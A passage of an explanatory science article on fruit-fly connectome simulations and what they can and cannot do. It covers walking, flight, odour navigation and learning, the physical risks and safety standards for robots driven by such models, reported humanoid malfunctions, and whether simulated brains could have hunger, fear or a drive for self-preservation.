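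He set the leg sensors to fire at up to 200 Hz, which he calls a guess, and no reflex appeared at 100 Hz. The wiring determines which motor neurons respond to the push, but whether they respond at all depends partly on the encoder.

The simulated fly did not stand, and its body stayed at the height of a limp one. The leg circuits produced a stepping rhythm when he ran them with a neuron model that uses smooth firing rates and receives a smooth command, but the spiking version almost never did. In the spiking model, sensory feedback made the front legs alternate, but the six legs never coordinated and the fly tipped over. To make it walk, he used the walking controller that comes with NeuroMechFly, the body in Eon's demonstration, and let a few descending neurons steer it. The walking speed then ranged from about 5 to 14 mm per second, depending on the actuator.

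Without training, the wiring also produced only part of flight. Spikes from the simulated motor neurons could power the wings, and a steady 12 spikes a second produced enough lift to carry the fly's weight. But the free-flying fly tipped past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. The halteres, the small organs flies use to sense rotation, activated the steering muscles in the simulation but did not correct a disturbance. The body stayed in the air only with a flight controller that other researchers had trained. With that controller stabilizing the fly, a single type of descending neuron turned it at about 400 degrees a second.

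This result makes SpikeCalls' drone harder to believe. If the simulated neurons set the thrust of four propellers with no separate flight controller, something in the encoder or decoder must be keeping the drone level, because the fly's wiring did not keep a fly level. A drone is a different machine, though, and a well-designed decoder could do much of the stabilizing even if it isn't called a flight controller.

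In September, Mineault described a full loop from sensation to movement in an intact connectome as a research problem. Muñoz Arias's results support this description for walking and flight, but the loop now works for a few simple responses, such as extending the proboscis on tasting sugar.

### The fly that followed its nose

The most striking claim for untrained wiring is that it can produce navigation. Minnick and colleagues put their network into a NeuroMechFly body and had it walk through nine arenas with 32 odour sources, most of them behind walls. The simulated fly reached 95% of the sources. With shuffled wiring, it reached 18%. When the team replayed the intact fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated start, ignoring sensory input, it reached 2%. They concluded that "the navigation comes from the measured wiring".

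Two hand-written rules connect this network to the body, and a built-in controller moves the legs. The leg motor neurons only adjust the size of the steps. To steer, the program compares the odour on the left and right of the head every 50 ms and multiplies the steps on the side with the stronger smell by

$$1 - 0.8\,|e|\,v$$

with a lower limit of 0.3. Shorter steps on one side turn the fly towards that side. The quantity $|e|$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the difference in odour. The program takes that difference directly from the arena, without passing it through the simulated brain, and amplifies it so much that a difference of 1% already brings $|e|$ to practically 1. The same 1% reaches the smell receptors as firing rates of 120.8 and 119.2 Hz.

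The network contributes $v$, which the team calls the valence. They calculate it from the output neurons of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells. Some of these neurons make a fly approach an odour and others make it turn away. The valence is the number of spikes from the approach neurons minus the number from the avoidance neurons, divided by a fixed constant. The formula explains most of the result when $|e|$ is set to 1 and the measured values are used.

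| Network | Valence $v$ | Step size on the side with the stronger odour |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.41 | 30% of normal |
| Shuffled | 0.11 | 91% of normal |
| Mushroom body removed | 0 | 100% of normal |

The intact fly turns sharply towards the smell, while the shuffled fly hardly turns. The network doesn't have to encode where the smell is to produce this difference, or even vary its output. In each of the intact fly's 180 runs, the mushroom body's output neurons fired an average of between 153.7 and 154.9 times per 50 ms step, so a constant would have worked as well. Minnick and colleagues confirmed this in a separate arena with three sources, where they removed the mushroom body and fixed $v$ at 1.44 by hand, and the fly still reached all three sources in all 20 runs.

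Muñoz Arias rebuilt the loop from the published description and separated the rule from the network in all nine arenas. The table shows the average number of sources reached, out of 32.

| Experiment | Intact | Shuffled | Mushroom body removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnick and colleagues, original loop | 30.25 | 5.8 | 3.45 |
| Muñoz Arias, rebuilt loop | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Rebuilt loop, valence fixed at 1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |
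| Rebuilt loop, odour rule off | 1.9 | not reported | not reported |

With the rule off, the intact network did no better than a random walk, although it still produced its full valence. With the valence fixed, networks with intact wiring, shuffled wiring or no mushroom body performed almost the same. In the male map, a shuffled network beat the intact one by 23.6 sources to 19.7, because he had rescaled the valence for each network separately and the shuffled one kept a high value.

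The rebuild reached only 71% of the sources instead of 95%, which missed the fidelity standard Muñoz Arias had set in advance, and he had to fill gaps such as the layout of the arenas. He worked alone, and an AI coding assistant wrote most of the code. Both papers are preprints. These reservations would be serious if his conclusion rested on the rebuild, but the original experiment with the fixed valence also supports it. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that their two rules limit what they can claim, and that restoring the valence does not show that the connectome computes the turn.

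The two papers mostly agree on the facts, and Muñoz Arias describes them better. The shuffling experiment shows that the real wiring carries activity from the smell receptors to the mushroom body's output, and that a shuffled network mostly fails to do this. It does not show that the wiring finds the way to food. The replay experiment cannot show that either, because replaying old commands also cuts off the rule's own comparison of left and right.

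His criticism does not affect other parts of the earlier paper. The 15 pathway tests did not involve the odour rule. In another experiment, the team switched off all the rules for turning and stimulated the steering neuron DNa01. Stimulating the left cell turned the fly 116 degrees left, and stimulating the right cell turned it 150 degrees right. The shuffled networks lacked this symmetry.

Muñoz Arias also tried odour navigation with his own walking stand-in, which the connectome steers through descending neurons without an odour rule. It reached 5.0 sources with the female map and 3.9 with the male. Replaying its commands without sensory input worked about as well, so its limited success came from the shape of its path.

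### Learning, and activity that does not stop

Minnick and colleagues also made their fly learn to avoid an odour. In a living fly, Kenyon cells in the mushroom body encode odours and excite the output neurons that drive approach and avoidance. If something bad happens while an odour is present, dopamine weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells, mostly those onto approach neurons. The next time the fly smells that odour, the drive to avoid it is stronger than the drive to approach it.

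The connectome does not contain this process, so the team added it as a rule. Each of 8,377 connections keeps a trace of its Kenyon cell's recent spikes, which fades within about 200 ms. While a reinforcement signal is on, the program records a reduction $d$ for the connection in every 50 ms step:

$$d = \eta\,k\,m$$

Here $k$ is the trace, $m$ is the number of spikes from the output neuron, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. At the end of the training episode, the program subtracts the sum of these reductions from the connection's strength, which cannot fall below zero. The experimenters switched the signal on and off themselves, rather than having the network's own dopamine neurons produce it.

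Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the odour source. After six training episodes of six seconds each, none did. The valence had fallen from 1.41 to −0.33. When the valence is negative, the steering rule shortens the steps on the side away from the odour, so the fly turns away from the odour.

However, the flies had not learned anything about the odour. In a control experiment, the team gave the reinforcement without the odour, and none of those 20 flies reached the source either. The cause was runaway activity in the Kenyon cells. A smell activates 5 to 10% of these cells in a living fly, but in the simulation every odour the team presented activated 68% of them, and 67% kept firing after the input had stopped. An input of only 5 Hz was enough to start this. Because most Kenyon cells were always active, the rule weakened their synapses with or without an odour.

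Muñoz Arias found the same fault in the female map, where about 7,900 neurons kept one another active after an odour. Both papers trace it largely to a group of excitatory cells in the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell. In living flies these cells excite their neighbours mainly through electrical junctions, but the model treats their many chemical synapses as full-strength excitation, which creates a powerful loop. Muñoz Arias deleted 36,261 of these connections and corrected the sign of APL, a neuron that inhibits the Kenyon cells in living flies but excited them in the model. The Strandbeest's loop of 410 neurons, which also lies in the smell and memory centres, may have a related cause. Anyone who interprets lasting activity in such a model as a mood or a purpose has to rule out this fault first.

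Minnick and colleagues left APL unchanged and reduced the output of the excitatory cells to 15% of the value in the map. Across eight odours, the typical share of active Kenyon cells fell to about 7%, close to the living fly's. With this change, the simulated flies learned the association. None of 20 reached the odour's source after reinforcement with the odour, while all 20 did after reinforcement without it.

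That is a real result about the circuit, but the team gave it a good deal of help. To get the learned avoidance, they also had to subtract avoidance spikes from approach spikes and confine the weakening to the parts of the mushroom body where flies store bad experiences. In an earlier version, which added up all the output neurons and let reinforcement reach every connection, 19 of 20 trained flies still walked to the source. A builder could use this arrangement to make a robot avoid whatever was paired with the signal, but the builder would choose the pairing, not the robot.

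### What the wiring predicts

When the link between an identified sensory neuron and an identified motor or command neuron is short, the wiring now predicts fairly well whether the target will respond. The sugar response has appeared in three wiring maps and in work by three groups. Looming detectors activate the giant fibre if they supply enough of its input. Certain descending neurons steer the body, but a separate system keeps it upright.

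How strongly a target responds is much less certain. Two simulations used the same female map, neuron equations, strength per synapse and level of sugar stimulation, but MN9 fired 1.9 times a second in Minnick and colleagues' simulation and about 20 times a second in Muñoz Arias's. They used different counts of the map's synapses, which may explain part of the gap. Shiu's team had already warned that absolute firing rates from such models were unlikely to be accurate.

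Predictions from one map may also fail in another. Muñoz Arias compared 16 results between the two animals and found that six matched and ten differed. When an object loomed on one side, the walking male fly signalled take-off in every run and the female never did, probably because much of the female's left visual system is missing or unlabelled in the data. The male also signalled take-off in 18 of 20 runs with a rotating drum, which is no threat to a fly. A robot with that command wired to its motors might try to flee from harmless surroundings.

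Untrained wiring still cannot make a simulated body walk on six legs, stay upright, or correct for a stumble or a gust of wind. These behaviours may depend on electrical junctions, neuromodulators, or connection strengths that synapse counts do not capture, and the simulated bodies may also be wrong. Muñoz Arias can't yet tell which of these explanations are right.

A missing response in the model is weak evidence about the animal. Real flies extend the proboscis when they step in sugar, but the simulated flies never did, with either map. The connections from the leg's sugar sensors to MN9 look complete. They run through three or four steps instead of two, and the signal dies out before it reaches MN9. So if a simulated fly doesn't do something real flies do, such as attack, the map may still contain the circuit for it, and changing the neuron model or the strength of a few synapses could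 make it work.

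## How could such a robot hurt someone without any intent?

A robot can injure someone without having an attack circuit. In June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration. According to Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". A robot driven by a simulated nervous system could do the same. Such a robot also has some faults of its own, because errors can enter at every stage between the sensors and the motors.

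### Where the loop can fail

The encoder has to convert a view of a living room into signals for a fly's neurons. *Fly Rig Anatomy* describes a Strandbeest whose software stimulates the looming detectors when the webcam picture expands by more than 15% a second. An object approaching at speed $v$ from distance $D$ expands at a rate of about $v/D$, so a person who fills the view and walks towards the webcam at 1 m/s crosses the threshold roughly 7 m away. In the builder's tests, those detectors made the giant fibre, the escape neuron, fire 132 times a second.

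An encoder can also leave out the most important information. SpikeCalls reports, citing Antipov, that the drone model's only outside information comes from a camera pointed at a hand. If so, the simulated neurons get no signal about a face near the propellers. Gaps in the map can have a similar effect. When Muñoz Arias showed his simulated flies a rotating drum, the fly built from the male map steered in both directions, but the one built from the female map, which has an incomplete left visual system, steered only to the right. A robot that relied on the female map might avoid obstacles on only one side.

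Runaway activity occurs in several of these models and can also reach the motors. Once the Strandbeest's loop of 410 neurons has switched on, the whole network keeps firing at about 12 Hz. If its 384 leg motor neurons fire at that rate, the decoder counts about 92 spikes in every 20 ms cycle. Unless the decoder subtracts these background spikes correctly, the machine may walk when nothing is happening in front of the camera.

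A decoder can also turn a small change in neural activity into a large movement. In Muñoz Arias's flight tests, descending neurons called DNg02 controlled wing power. Activating one more pair widens a living fly's wingbeat by 1.84 degrees, but in the simulation it added 23 to 49 degrees, so wing power was nearly all or nothing. With feedback from the halteres, the female map could vary its lift more gradually. Without that finer control, a drone might sit on the floor and then shoot up to the ceiling.

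The last problem is delay. The Strandbeest's webcam takes a picture every 33 ms, its encoder smooths the motion over about 60 ms, and the simulation runs in 20 ms steps. With a graphics card, a movement in front of the camera therefore takes roughly a tenth of a second to affect the motors, plus the time the signal spends in the simulated neurons. On an ordinary processor, each 20 ms step takes about 85 ms to compute, so a neural response that should take 100 ms takes 425 ms.

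A late correction can be worse than none. Suppose a robot's body rocks from side to side, and its controller pushes against the last tilt it measured. If the push arrives half a rocking period late, the body is already leaning the other way, and the push tips it further. For a body that rocks back and forth once every 0.85 seconds, that delay is 425 ms.

### Mass, speed and force

How much harm these faults can do depends mainly on the body. A moving machine of mass $m$ and speed $v$ has kinetic energy

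$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

A robot that topples from standing also releases the energy stored in its height. If its weight is spread evenly over a height $h$, its centre of gravity drops by $h/2$ and the fall releases

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mgh$$

where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². The humanoid in the table has the weight and height that Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, gives for the H1, a model from the Chinese company Unitree. The other masses and all the speeds are assumptions.

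| Machine | Mass | Movement | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small walking machine | 0.5 kg | Walking at 0.2 m/s | 0.01 J |
| Miniature drone | 0.05 kg | Flying at 5 m/s | 0.6 J |
| Humanoid | 47 kg | Walking at 1 m/s | 24 J |
| Humanoid | 47 kg | Falling from a height of 1.8 m | 415 J |

The falling humanoid releases over 600 times as much energy as the drone carries and about 40,000 times as much as the walking machine. If it fell like a rigid rod, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. A real robot bends and may brake its fall, so this speed is closer to the worst case. A one-milligram fruit fly moving at 14 mm/s carries about a ten-billionth of a joule, so a builder who connects the fly's wiring to a larger body supplies practically all the energy.

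Kinetic energy increases with the square of speed. The fly in Muñoz Arias's walking tests has almost eight times as much kinetic energy with the fastest actuators as with the slowest. A builder can therefore make the same brain simulation more dangerous just by fitting faster motors.

The injury also depends on how abruptly the body stops. The average force of a collision is the energy divided by the stopping distance. If the walking humanoid stops within 1 cm against someone who cannot move away, the force is about 2,350 N, the weight of 240 kg. With 5 cm of padding, it is 470 N. The drone, stopping within 1 cm, exerts about 60 N, but a propeller blade concentrates its force on a thin edge and can cut skin or injure an eye.

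Motors can also hurt someone even when the limb moves slowly. A joint with a torque of 60 N·m presses with 200 N at a point 30 cm from the joint, and keeps pressing for as long as the command lasts. A person trapped against a wall needs the motor to stop or give way.

### Safeguards outside the brain

Each command to the Strandbeest carries a sequence number and a checksum, so the machine can reject late or damaged ones. A timer outside the simulated nervous system stops the motors after 500 ms without a command. It works whatever has gone wrong in the brain simulation, but only if the commands stop.

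The half-second timer often won't stop the motors, because a network stuck in runaway activity still produces a command in every cycle. Even on the slow processor, the machine would receive a command about every 85 ms, so the timer would never run out. When the timer does run out, a faster body will already have moved a long way. At the speeds in the table, the walking machine covers 10 cm before its motors stop, the humanoid half a metre and the drone 2.5 m.

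Limits on speed and force also deal with wrong commands that arrive on time. A builder can cap the motors' speed and current in the machine's own electronics, after the decoder, so that no pattern of spikes can exceed the cap. Halving the top speed cuts the kinetic energy to a quarter. Such caps reduce performance, as happened when Muñoz Arias capped the simulated flight muscle in his model, though not as a safety measure. In short runs without the cap, lift had reached up to three times the fly's weight. The cap held it to 1.39 times, but a steady signal that had been just enough to hold the fly up now supported only 71% of its weight.

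An emergency stop is simple for a machine that stands without power, such as a Strandbeest, but a drone falls when its motors stop. The miniature drone in the table would gain about 1 J of kinetic energy in a 2 m fall, more than it had in level flight. Kiến Thức's *Robot Nga gây tranh cãi khi lao về phía khách hàng* describes the same problem for a two-legged robot, which may fall on somebody if its motors are cut but may continue a faulty movement if they are left on. The H1 has a compromise called damping, which switches the motors off but leaves resistance in the joints. Top 3D Shop's *Unitree H1 Humanoid Robot (w/ AI)* lists it as a soft emergency stop.

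Distance protects people even when the controls fail. For a humanoid as tall as the H1, a barrier should be at least 1.8 m away, because the robot can fall that far, plus the distance it can walk before it stops. The person holding the stop control needs to stand that far away too. At a demonstration in China, a robot kicked the remote controller out of its engineer's hands, according to Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns*. The engineer recovered it and regained control, and nobody announced a cause.

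A robot that must share a space with people needs to detect them and yield on contact. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that recent work emphasizes sensors that anticipate collisions, joints that give way, and controllers that cope with hardware failures and falls. None of these measures requires anyone to explain what a simulated brain is doing.

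### Standards for robots that can fall over

Most of the rules for such safeguards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and were developed for machines that stay upright without active balancing. In a report on humanoids, the engineering association IEEE (2025) concluded that most robot standards are written for fixed or statically stable systems and don't account for a body that must keep moving to stay balanced.

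| Standard | Subject | Status | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Industrial robots | In force since February 2025 | Written for industrial robots rather than robots among the public |
| ISO 3691-4:2023 | Driverless industrial trucks, including some mobile robots | In force | Excludes robots that actively balance |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Robots used in personal care and services | In force, with a replacement in final draft in June 2026 | Does not cover industrial use |
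| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that actively balance, on legs or wheels | Committee draft in June 2026 | Excludes homes, public places and aircraft |

ISO (2025) published the current edition of the first standard, ISO 10218. Before work on the fourth standard began, BSI, the British standards body, explained that it was needed because ISO 10218 did not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and neither of the other two covered a balancing robot in a factory. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* adds that falls, balance recovery and whole-body contact fit neither the rules for fixed robots nor those for trucks.

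ISO's new draft standard applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. That would include a humanoid whether it is driven by a brain simulation or an ordinary controller. However, the draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. According to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, development began in July 2025 and should take three years, which would put the finished standard around mid-2028.

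The revised ISO 13482 will matter more for robots outside industry. Its final draft covers personal and commercial service robots, and bases its safety requirements on the conditions of physical contact with people. It could apply to a humanoid sold as a shop assistant. It less clearly applies to a hobbyist's one-off experiment at home, so the builder's own precautions matter most there.

China is writing standards for humanoid robots quickly because it is deploying them quickly. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the country's industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards for them by 2028, including rules on safety governance and testing. In July the ministry had counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models, over half the world total. By late October regulators had approved six national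 standards, including one on how humanoids perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

Many of the reported accidents happened at public shows, which the draft for industrial robots would not cover. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a humanoid that collided with an elderly spectator in Chengdu and injured them, and attributes the collision to a malfunction.

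### Malfunctions that looked like attacks

The best-known recent example comes from REK, a company that stages robot fights. In July 2025 its founder, Cix Liv, posted a video of a humanoid robot hanging from a small crane. The robot suddenly flails its arms and legs, as though fighting to get free, until the crane crashes to the ground, narrowly missing the people nearby. Liv joked that the robot had "completely lost his mind".

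Liv then gave a technical reason: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". A policy here is a trained rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands. If this one was trained on a robot whose feet could push against a floor, it might have kept commanding corrections that couldn't restore balance while the robot hung in the air. A brain simulation could have a similar mismatch if its encoder supplied signals that no living fly would receive.

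This explanation is plausible, but it rests on Liv's word, and he was asking people to make the video go viral. Futurism said the video might be a publicity stunt, and Ngo noted that nobody had independently verified it. Futurism identified the robot as a Unitree G1, but Ngo identified it as an H1. Unitree did not respond to Fox News by the outlet's deadline.

In a video from May 2025, an H1 robot thrashed about while suspended in a Chinese factory, and viewers saw this as aggression. heise's *Malfunction* gives a coding error as the probable cause and criticizes the safety of the test setup. This explanation was an informed guess and did not come from an investigation.

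A case at a festival in Tianjin that February is slightly better documented, because both the manufacturer, Unitree, and the organizers commented. An H1 in a bright jacket lurched towards spectators behind a barrier, and security staff pulled it back. The OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) says that the person it approached had held out a hand to shake. OODA Loop's *Tianjin Robot Incident Raises Alarm Over Public Safety and Robotics* reports that nobody was hurt and that Unitree blamed a "program setting or sensor error". The Daily Mail's *Chilling moment humanoid robot 'attacks' crowd at Chinese festival* (2025) reports that the organizers called it a "simple robot failure" and said that the robot had passed earlier safety tests. Both had an interest in playing the incident down, and although their accounts point to a malfunction, they don't establish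 whether a program setting or a sensor caused it.

A video from a Russian electronics shop, posted on 31 August 2026, looks even more like retaliation. A customer offers a humanoid his hand, gets no response and gives it a light push. The robot then advances on him, swinging its arms and kicking. Mint's *Russian store robot video viral* lists as possible explanations an attempt to regain balance, a faulty orientation sensor, remote control and a staged advertisement. A robot has to step and move its limbs to stay upright after a push, so the timing alone does not show that it was reacting to the person. But balance recovery explains the first few steps better than it explains the continued advance, and the shop's own publicity makes staging hard to rule out.

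A robot that seems to attack someone is sometimes reacting to that person's movements. During one session, a remotely controlled Unitree G1 kicked its trainer between the legs, then doubled over as he did. Notebookcheck's *Reddit laughs as humanoid robot kicks its trainer between the legs* describes the kick as an apparent misreading of the trainer's movements and the robot's show of pain as mimicry.

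## Does a simulated brain have drives such as hunger, fear or self-preservation?

The humanoids in those videos were neither hungry nor afraid, because nobody had built either state into them. A copied fly brain is different because the original fly could be hungry or afraid. A drive is an internal state that pushes an animal towards a type of outcome, such as eating, and subsides once the animal achieves it. Drives matter for danger because an animal with a strong drive keeps trying after its first attempt fails. Whether a simulation inherits drives depends on how they arise in the living fly, and much of that process happens outside the wiring between neurons.

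### Hunger in a living fly

A day without food lowers the glucose in a fly's blood from more than 50 millimoles per litre (mM) to about 20, and some of the fly's brain cells detect this directly. At the higher level, glucose enters a small group of neurons that release hugin, a peptide (a small protein-like signalling molecule). The neurons turn the glucose into ATP, the cell's fuel, which closes their potassium channels and makes the neurons more active. Hugin then activates a second group of neurons, whose own peptide makes the sweet-sensing cells of the proboscis less responsive. At 20 mM the hugin neurons no longer respond to glucose, so this suppression stops and the fly extends its proboscis more readily to sugar. Dopamine has the same effect on feeding because it makes the sweet-sensing cells more responsive.

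Hunger also changes the sense of smell. Starvation lowers the fly's insulin, and *Catching more flies with vinegar* describes two effects of this drop. Some smell neurons make more receptors for a peptide called short neuropeptide F, so faint food odours become attractive. Another peptide, tachykinin, weakens a channel that normally makes flies avoid unpleasant smells. *Starvation promotes concerted modulation of appetitive olfactory behavior via parallel neuromodulatory circuits* reports the experiments behind this account, which timed how long starved and fed flies took to find apple cider vinegar at different concentrations. Flies usually ignore very weak or very strong vinegar, because it suggests fruit that is barely ripe or already rotten, but hungry flies are less choosy.

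According to *The Dilemmas of the Gourmet Fly*, a fly acts on what it has learned about food odours only when it is hungry. In a fed fly, certain dopamine neurons steadily suppress the output of the mushroom body, the centre for learning about smells. In a starved fly, a hunger peptide inhibits those neurons, and the memories can guide the fly to food again.

A starved fly becomes noticeably less sensitive to sweetness after feeding on sugar for fifteen minutes, but the usual laboratory food without sucrose has no immediate effect. When researchers activate the insulin-producing cells of a fly that has just eaten, its blood sugar falls and it becomes more sensitive to sweetness again. So blood sugar seems to control this part of hunger more than the act of eating does.

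### Drive as a distance

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this cycle into a formula. In its simplest form, the drive $D$ is the distance between a bodily variable $h$, such as blood sugar, and its set point $h^*$. The reward $r$ for an action that changes the variable from $h$ to $h'$ is the reduction in that distance:

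$$D(h) = |h^* - h| \qquad\qquad r = D(h) - D(h')$$

The table applies this to the fly. It takes 50 mM as the set point and assumes that a meal adds 15 mM.

| Blood sugar before | Blood sugar after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mM | 35 mM | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 35 mM | 50 mM | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 45 mM | 60 mM | 5 | 10 | −5 |

The same meal is a reward for a starved fly and slightly unpleasant for one that is nearly full. An animal that learns from such rewards will look for food when it needs it and stop when it has had enough.

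The full version covers several needs at once, such as sugar and water:

$$D = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

If $n$ is larger than $m$, the same mouthful is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. With $n=4$ and $m=3$, for example, raising the fly's blood sugar by 5 mM gives a reward of about 20 when the fly is 30 mM short and about 13 when it is 10 mM short.

The formula applies only to a model with some quantity that can run short, and the brain model of Shiu and colleagues has none. Each neuron has a voltage and an input, and both settle within a fraction of a second. The model's proboscis neuron responds to sugar, but it would respond as strongly to the thousandth drop as to the first, so the model has a feeding reflex without hunger.

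A model neuron's return to its resting voltage of −52 mV is not a drive like hunger, although the formula, applied mechanically, would treat that voltage as a set point and give every neuron a drive to rest. The leak pulls the neuron back to that voltage whatever the body does, while hunger goes away only if the fly finds something to eat.

A model with no way to change state responds to water the same way however much it drinks. A thirsty fly extends its proboscis to water. In Shiu's model, water activates the proboscis neuron, so the simulation always behaves as though it were thirsty. In the larger network of Minnick and colleagues, which uses the same neuron equations, water alone leaves that neuron silent, so the simulation never behaves as though it were thirsty.

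### What the models leave out

Eon Systems lists hunger, fullness, arousal, mating, egg-laying and recent experience as conditions that change how a living fly responds to the same stimulus, and acknowledges that its model largely lacks them.

Metabolism is also missing, although Muñoz Arias came close to including it. His program tracks the energy that each simulated muscle or motor draws from its supply, which he says "plays the role of metabolism". In short runs, producing enough wing power to hover took 133 to 166 watts per kilogram of flight muscle. But the sensors he describes cover touch, taste, smell, sight and movement, and none of them signals to the nervous system how much energy the body has spent. The tethered fly could beat its wings without getting tired or hungry for as long as the computer ran.

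These models leave out most of the differences between chemical signals. They sort neurons broadly into excitatory and inhibitory ones, as the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) notes of Shiu's model. In Muñoz Arias's version, a neuron inhibits others if more than half of its output sites probably release GABA or glutamate, and otherwise it excites them. A hugin neuron in such a network has synapses like any other, but it can't detect glucose or release a peptide that changes the sense of taste for the next half hour.

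Finally, the simulated brain lacks the resting activity of a real one, so a hunger signal that works by quietening other cells has no effect. Random activity is a poor substitute. When Minnick's team gave every neuron a background input of 2 Hz, the proboscis neuron's response to sugar fell to 0.35 Hz and no longer passed their test.

Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder (2013) argued in *From the connectome to brain function* that the missing states are not implicit in the wiring. Much of their evidence comes from the worm and from a cluster of about 30 neurons that moves a crab's stomach. Researchers have known the crab circuit's wiring for decades, but the same wiring produces different rhythms under different neuromodulators, and a neuron can switch from one rhythm to another. On Bargmann and Marder's account, a wiring map contains many possible circuits, and neuromodulators determine which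 is active at a given moment.

*Neural basis of hunger-driven behaviour in Drosophila* describes an experiment in which fed flies sought vinegar after researchers made their vinegar-sensing neurons produce extra receptors for short neuropeptide F. A connectome does not show how many receptors a cell has, so two flies with identical connectomes could behave as differently as a starving fly and a full one.

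Münch, Goldschmidt and Ribeiro imaged neural activity in the lower part of the fly brain for *Distinct internal states interact to shape food choice by modulating sensorimotor processing*, and found that the fly's metabolic state altered processing across large sections of that region. Reproducing hunger faithfully would require changing many parts of the model together.

### Fleeing, fear and the off switch

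Escape is the behaviour most likely to make a simulated fly look frightened. In Muñoz Arias's simulated male fly, an expanding disc made the giant fibre, the escape neuron, fire at 114 to 123 Hz. The take-off detector required two spikes within 10 ms, and a receding disc never triggered it. The response is useful and fairly selective, and he calls it a flinch in his summary for general readers.

A flinch can happen without fear. In *A framework for studying emotions across species* (2014), David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs proposed criteria for recognizing emotion-like states from behaviour, without assuming that the animal has conscious feelings. Their criteria include persistence (the state outlasts its cause), scalability (a stronger or repeated threat produces a stronger state), generalisation (the state also changes how the animal responds to other things, such as food) and valence (the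 state is good or bad for the animal in some sense).

Living flies meet these criteria to some degree. William Gibson and colleagues passed a shadow over flies several times (*Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state of defensive arousal in Drosophila*, 2015). With more passes, the flies ran faster and hopped more, and they stayed agitated after the shadow had gone. Flies that had been feeding left the food and took a while to come back.

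In the simulated networks, the escape response grows with the strength of the stimulus. When Minnick and colleagues stimulated one type of looming detector at 80, 150 and 250 Hz, the giant fibre's firing rose by 0.5, 9.6 and 19.6 Hz. But many simple reflexes are graded too, so this is weak evidence of fear. It would be stronger evidence if the response persisted after the threat was gone and generalised to other situations. To test this, an experimenter could show the simulated fly a looming disc, remove it, wait ten seconds and offer sugar. A frightened animal would probably be slower to feed. Shiu's equations have no variable that stores the threat for those ten seconds, so the model should feed as usual unless the disc has set off runaway activity.

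Runaway activity outlasts its cause, as an emotion would, but it barely increases with stronger input. In Minnick's unmodified network, raising the input from 5 to 120 Hz increases the share of active Kenyon cells only from 68% to 77%. An emotion-like state should depend much more on what has happened to the animal.

A wish to go on existing would require much more than fear. Evolution favoured the circuit that makes a fly jump away from a swatter because jumping helps the fly survive. The fly doesn't need any idea of survival or death to use that circuit, and a simulation of its brain would copy the circuit at most.

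When somebody switches off Shiu's model, the computer finishes a step of 0.1 ms and does not begin the next one. No voltage or input in the model depends on whether another step will follow, so the network has no way to anticipate the shutdown. If the user saves the current values, the simulation can resume a year later exactly where it stopped.

A robot with such a simulation might still appear to resist being switched off. A hand reaching for the off switch grows larger in the camera's view, which could activate the looming detectors and make the robot back away. The same reflex would make it back away from a hand offering sugar. The owner could test whether the robot is resisting shutdown or only reacting to the hand by shutting it down remotely, since a looming reflex cannot respond to a radio signal.

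The science fiction writer Peter Watts (2012), in *Pursuant to Last Post’s Comment Thread about Machine Suffering…*, doubted that an artificial intelligence would fear for its life without the brain structures that evolved to produce fear. He made an exception for brain emulation, because a good model of a brain would behave like the original, and then "you're talking about an AI with wants and needs". Several readers replied that any sufficiently intelligent system with a goal would protect itself to achieve it, which is a different route to self-preservation and requires planning. Watts's exception seems right, but it depends on the model being good, and present fly simulations leave out the parts that would make it apply.

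### The fly that plays Doom

Alex Wormuth's Doom project is the best-known attempt to give a simulated fly something like a reason to survive. The Russian games site Playground.ru gives the most detailed description. The program converts each frame of the game into 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals for the simulated light receptors, then translates the neurons' activity into moving, turning and shooting. When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons of the type PPL101. This changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections onto MBON11, an output neuron of the mushroom body.

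These neurons are a sensible choice because, in living flies, PPL101 carries punishment signals, such as those caused by an electric shock, and helps the fly learn to avoid whatever came with the punishment. Hunger also appears to quieten this type of dopamine neuron, which older papers call MB-MP1, and this helps hunger control food memories. Wormuth's damage signal reproduces the punishment role but not the role in food memory, because the simulation has no hunger.

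Wormuth wrote in a post of 6 September, reproduced by Gizmodo (2026), that damage triggers the stimulus "as reinforcement". The post ends with the question "Will the fly learn to survive?", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Some retellings present this question as a result, or at least describe a more ambitious design. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, describes the system as "rewarding survival and punishing mistakes", although the quoted post mentions only a response to damage.

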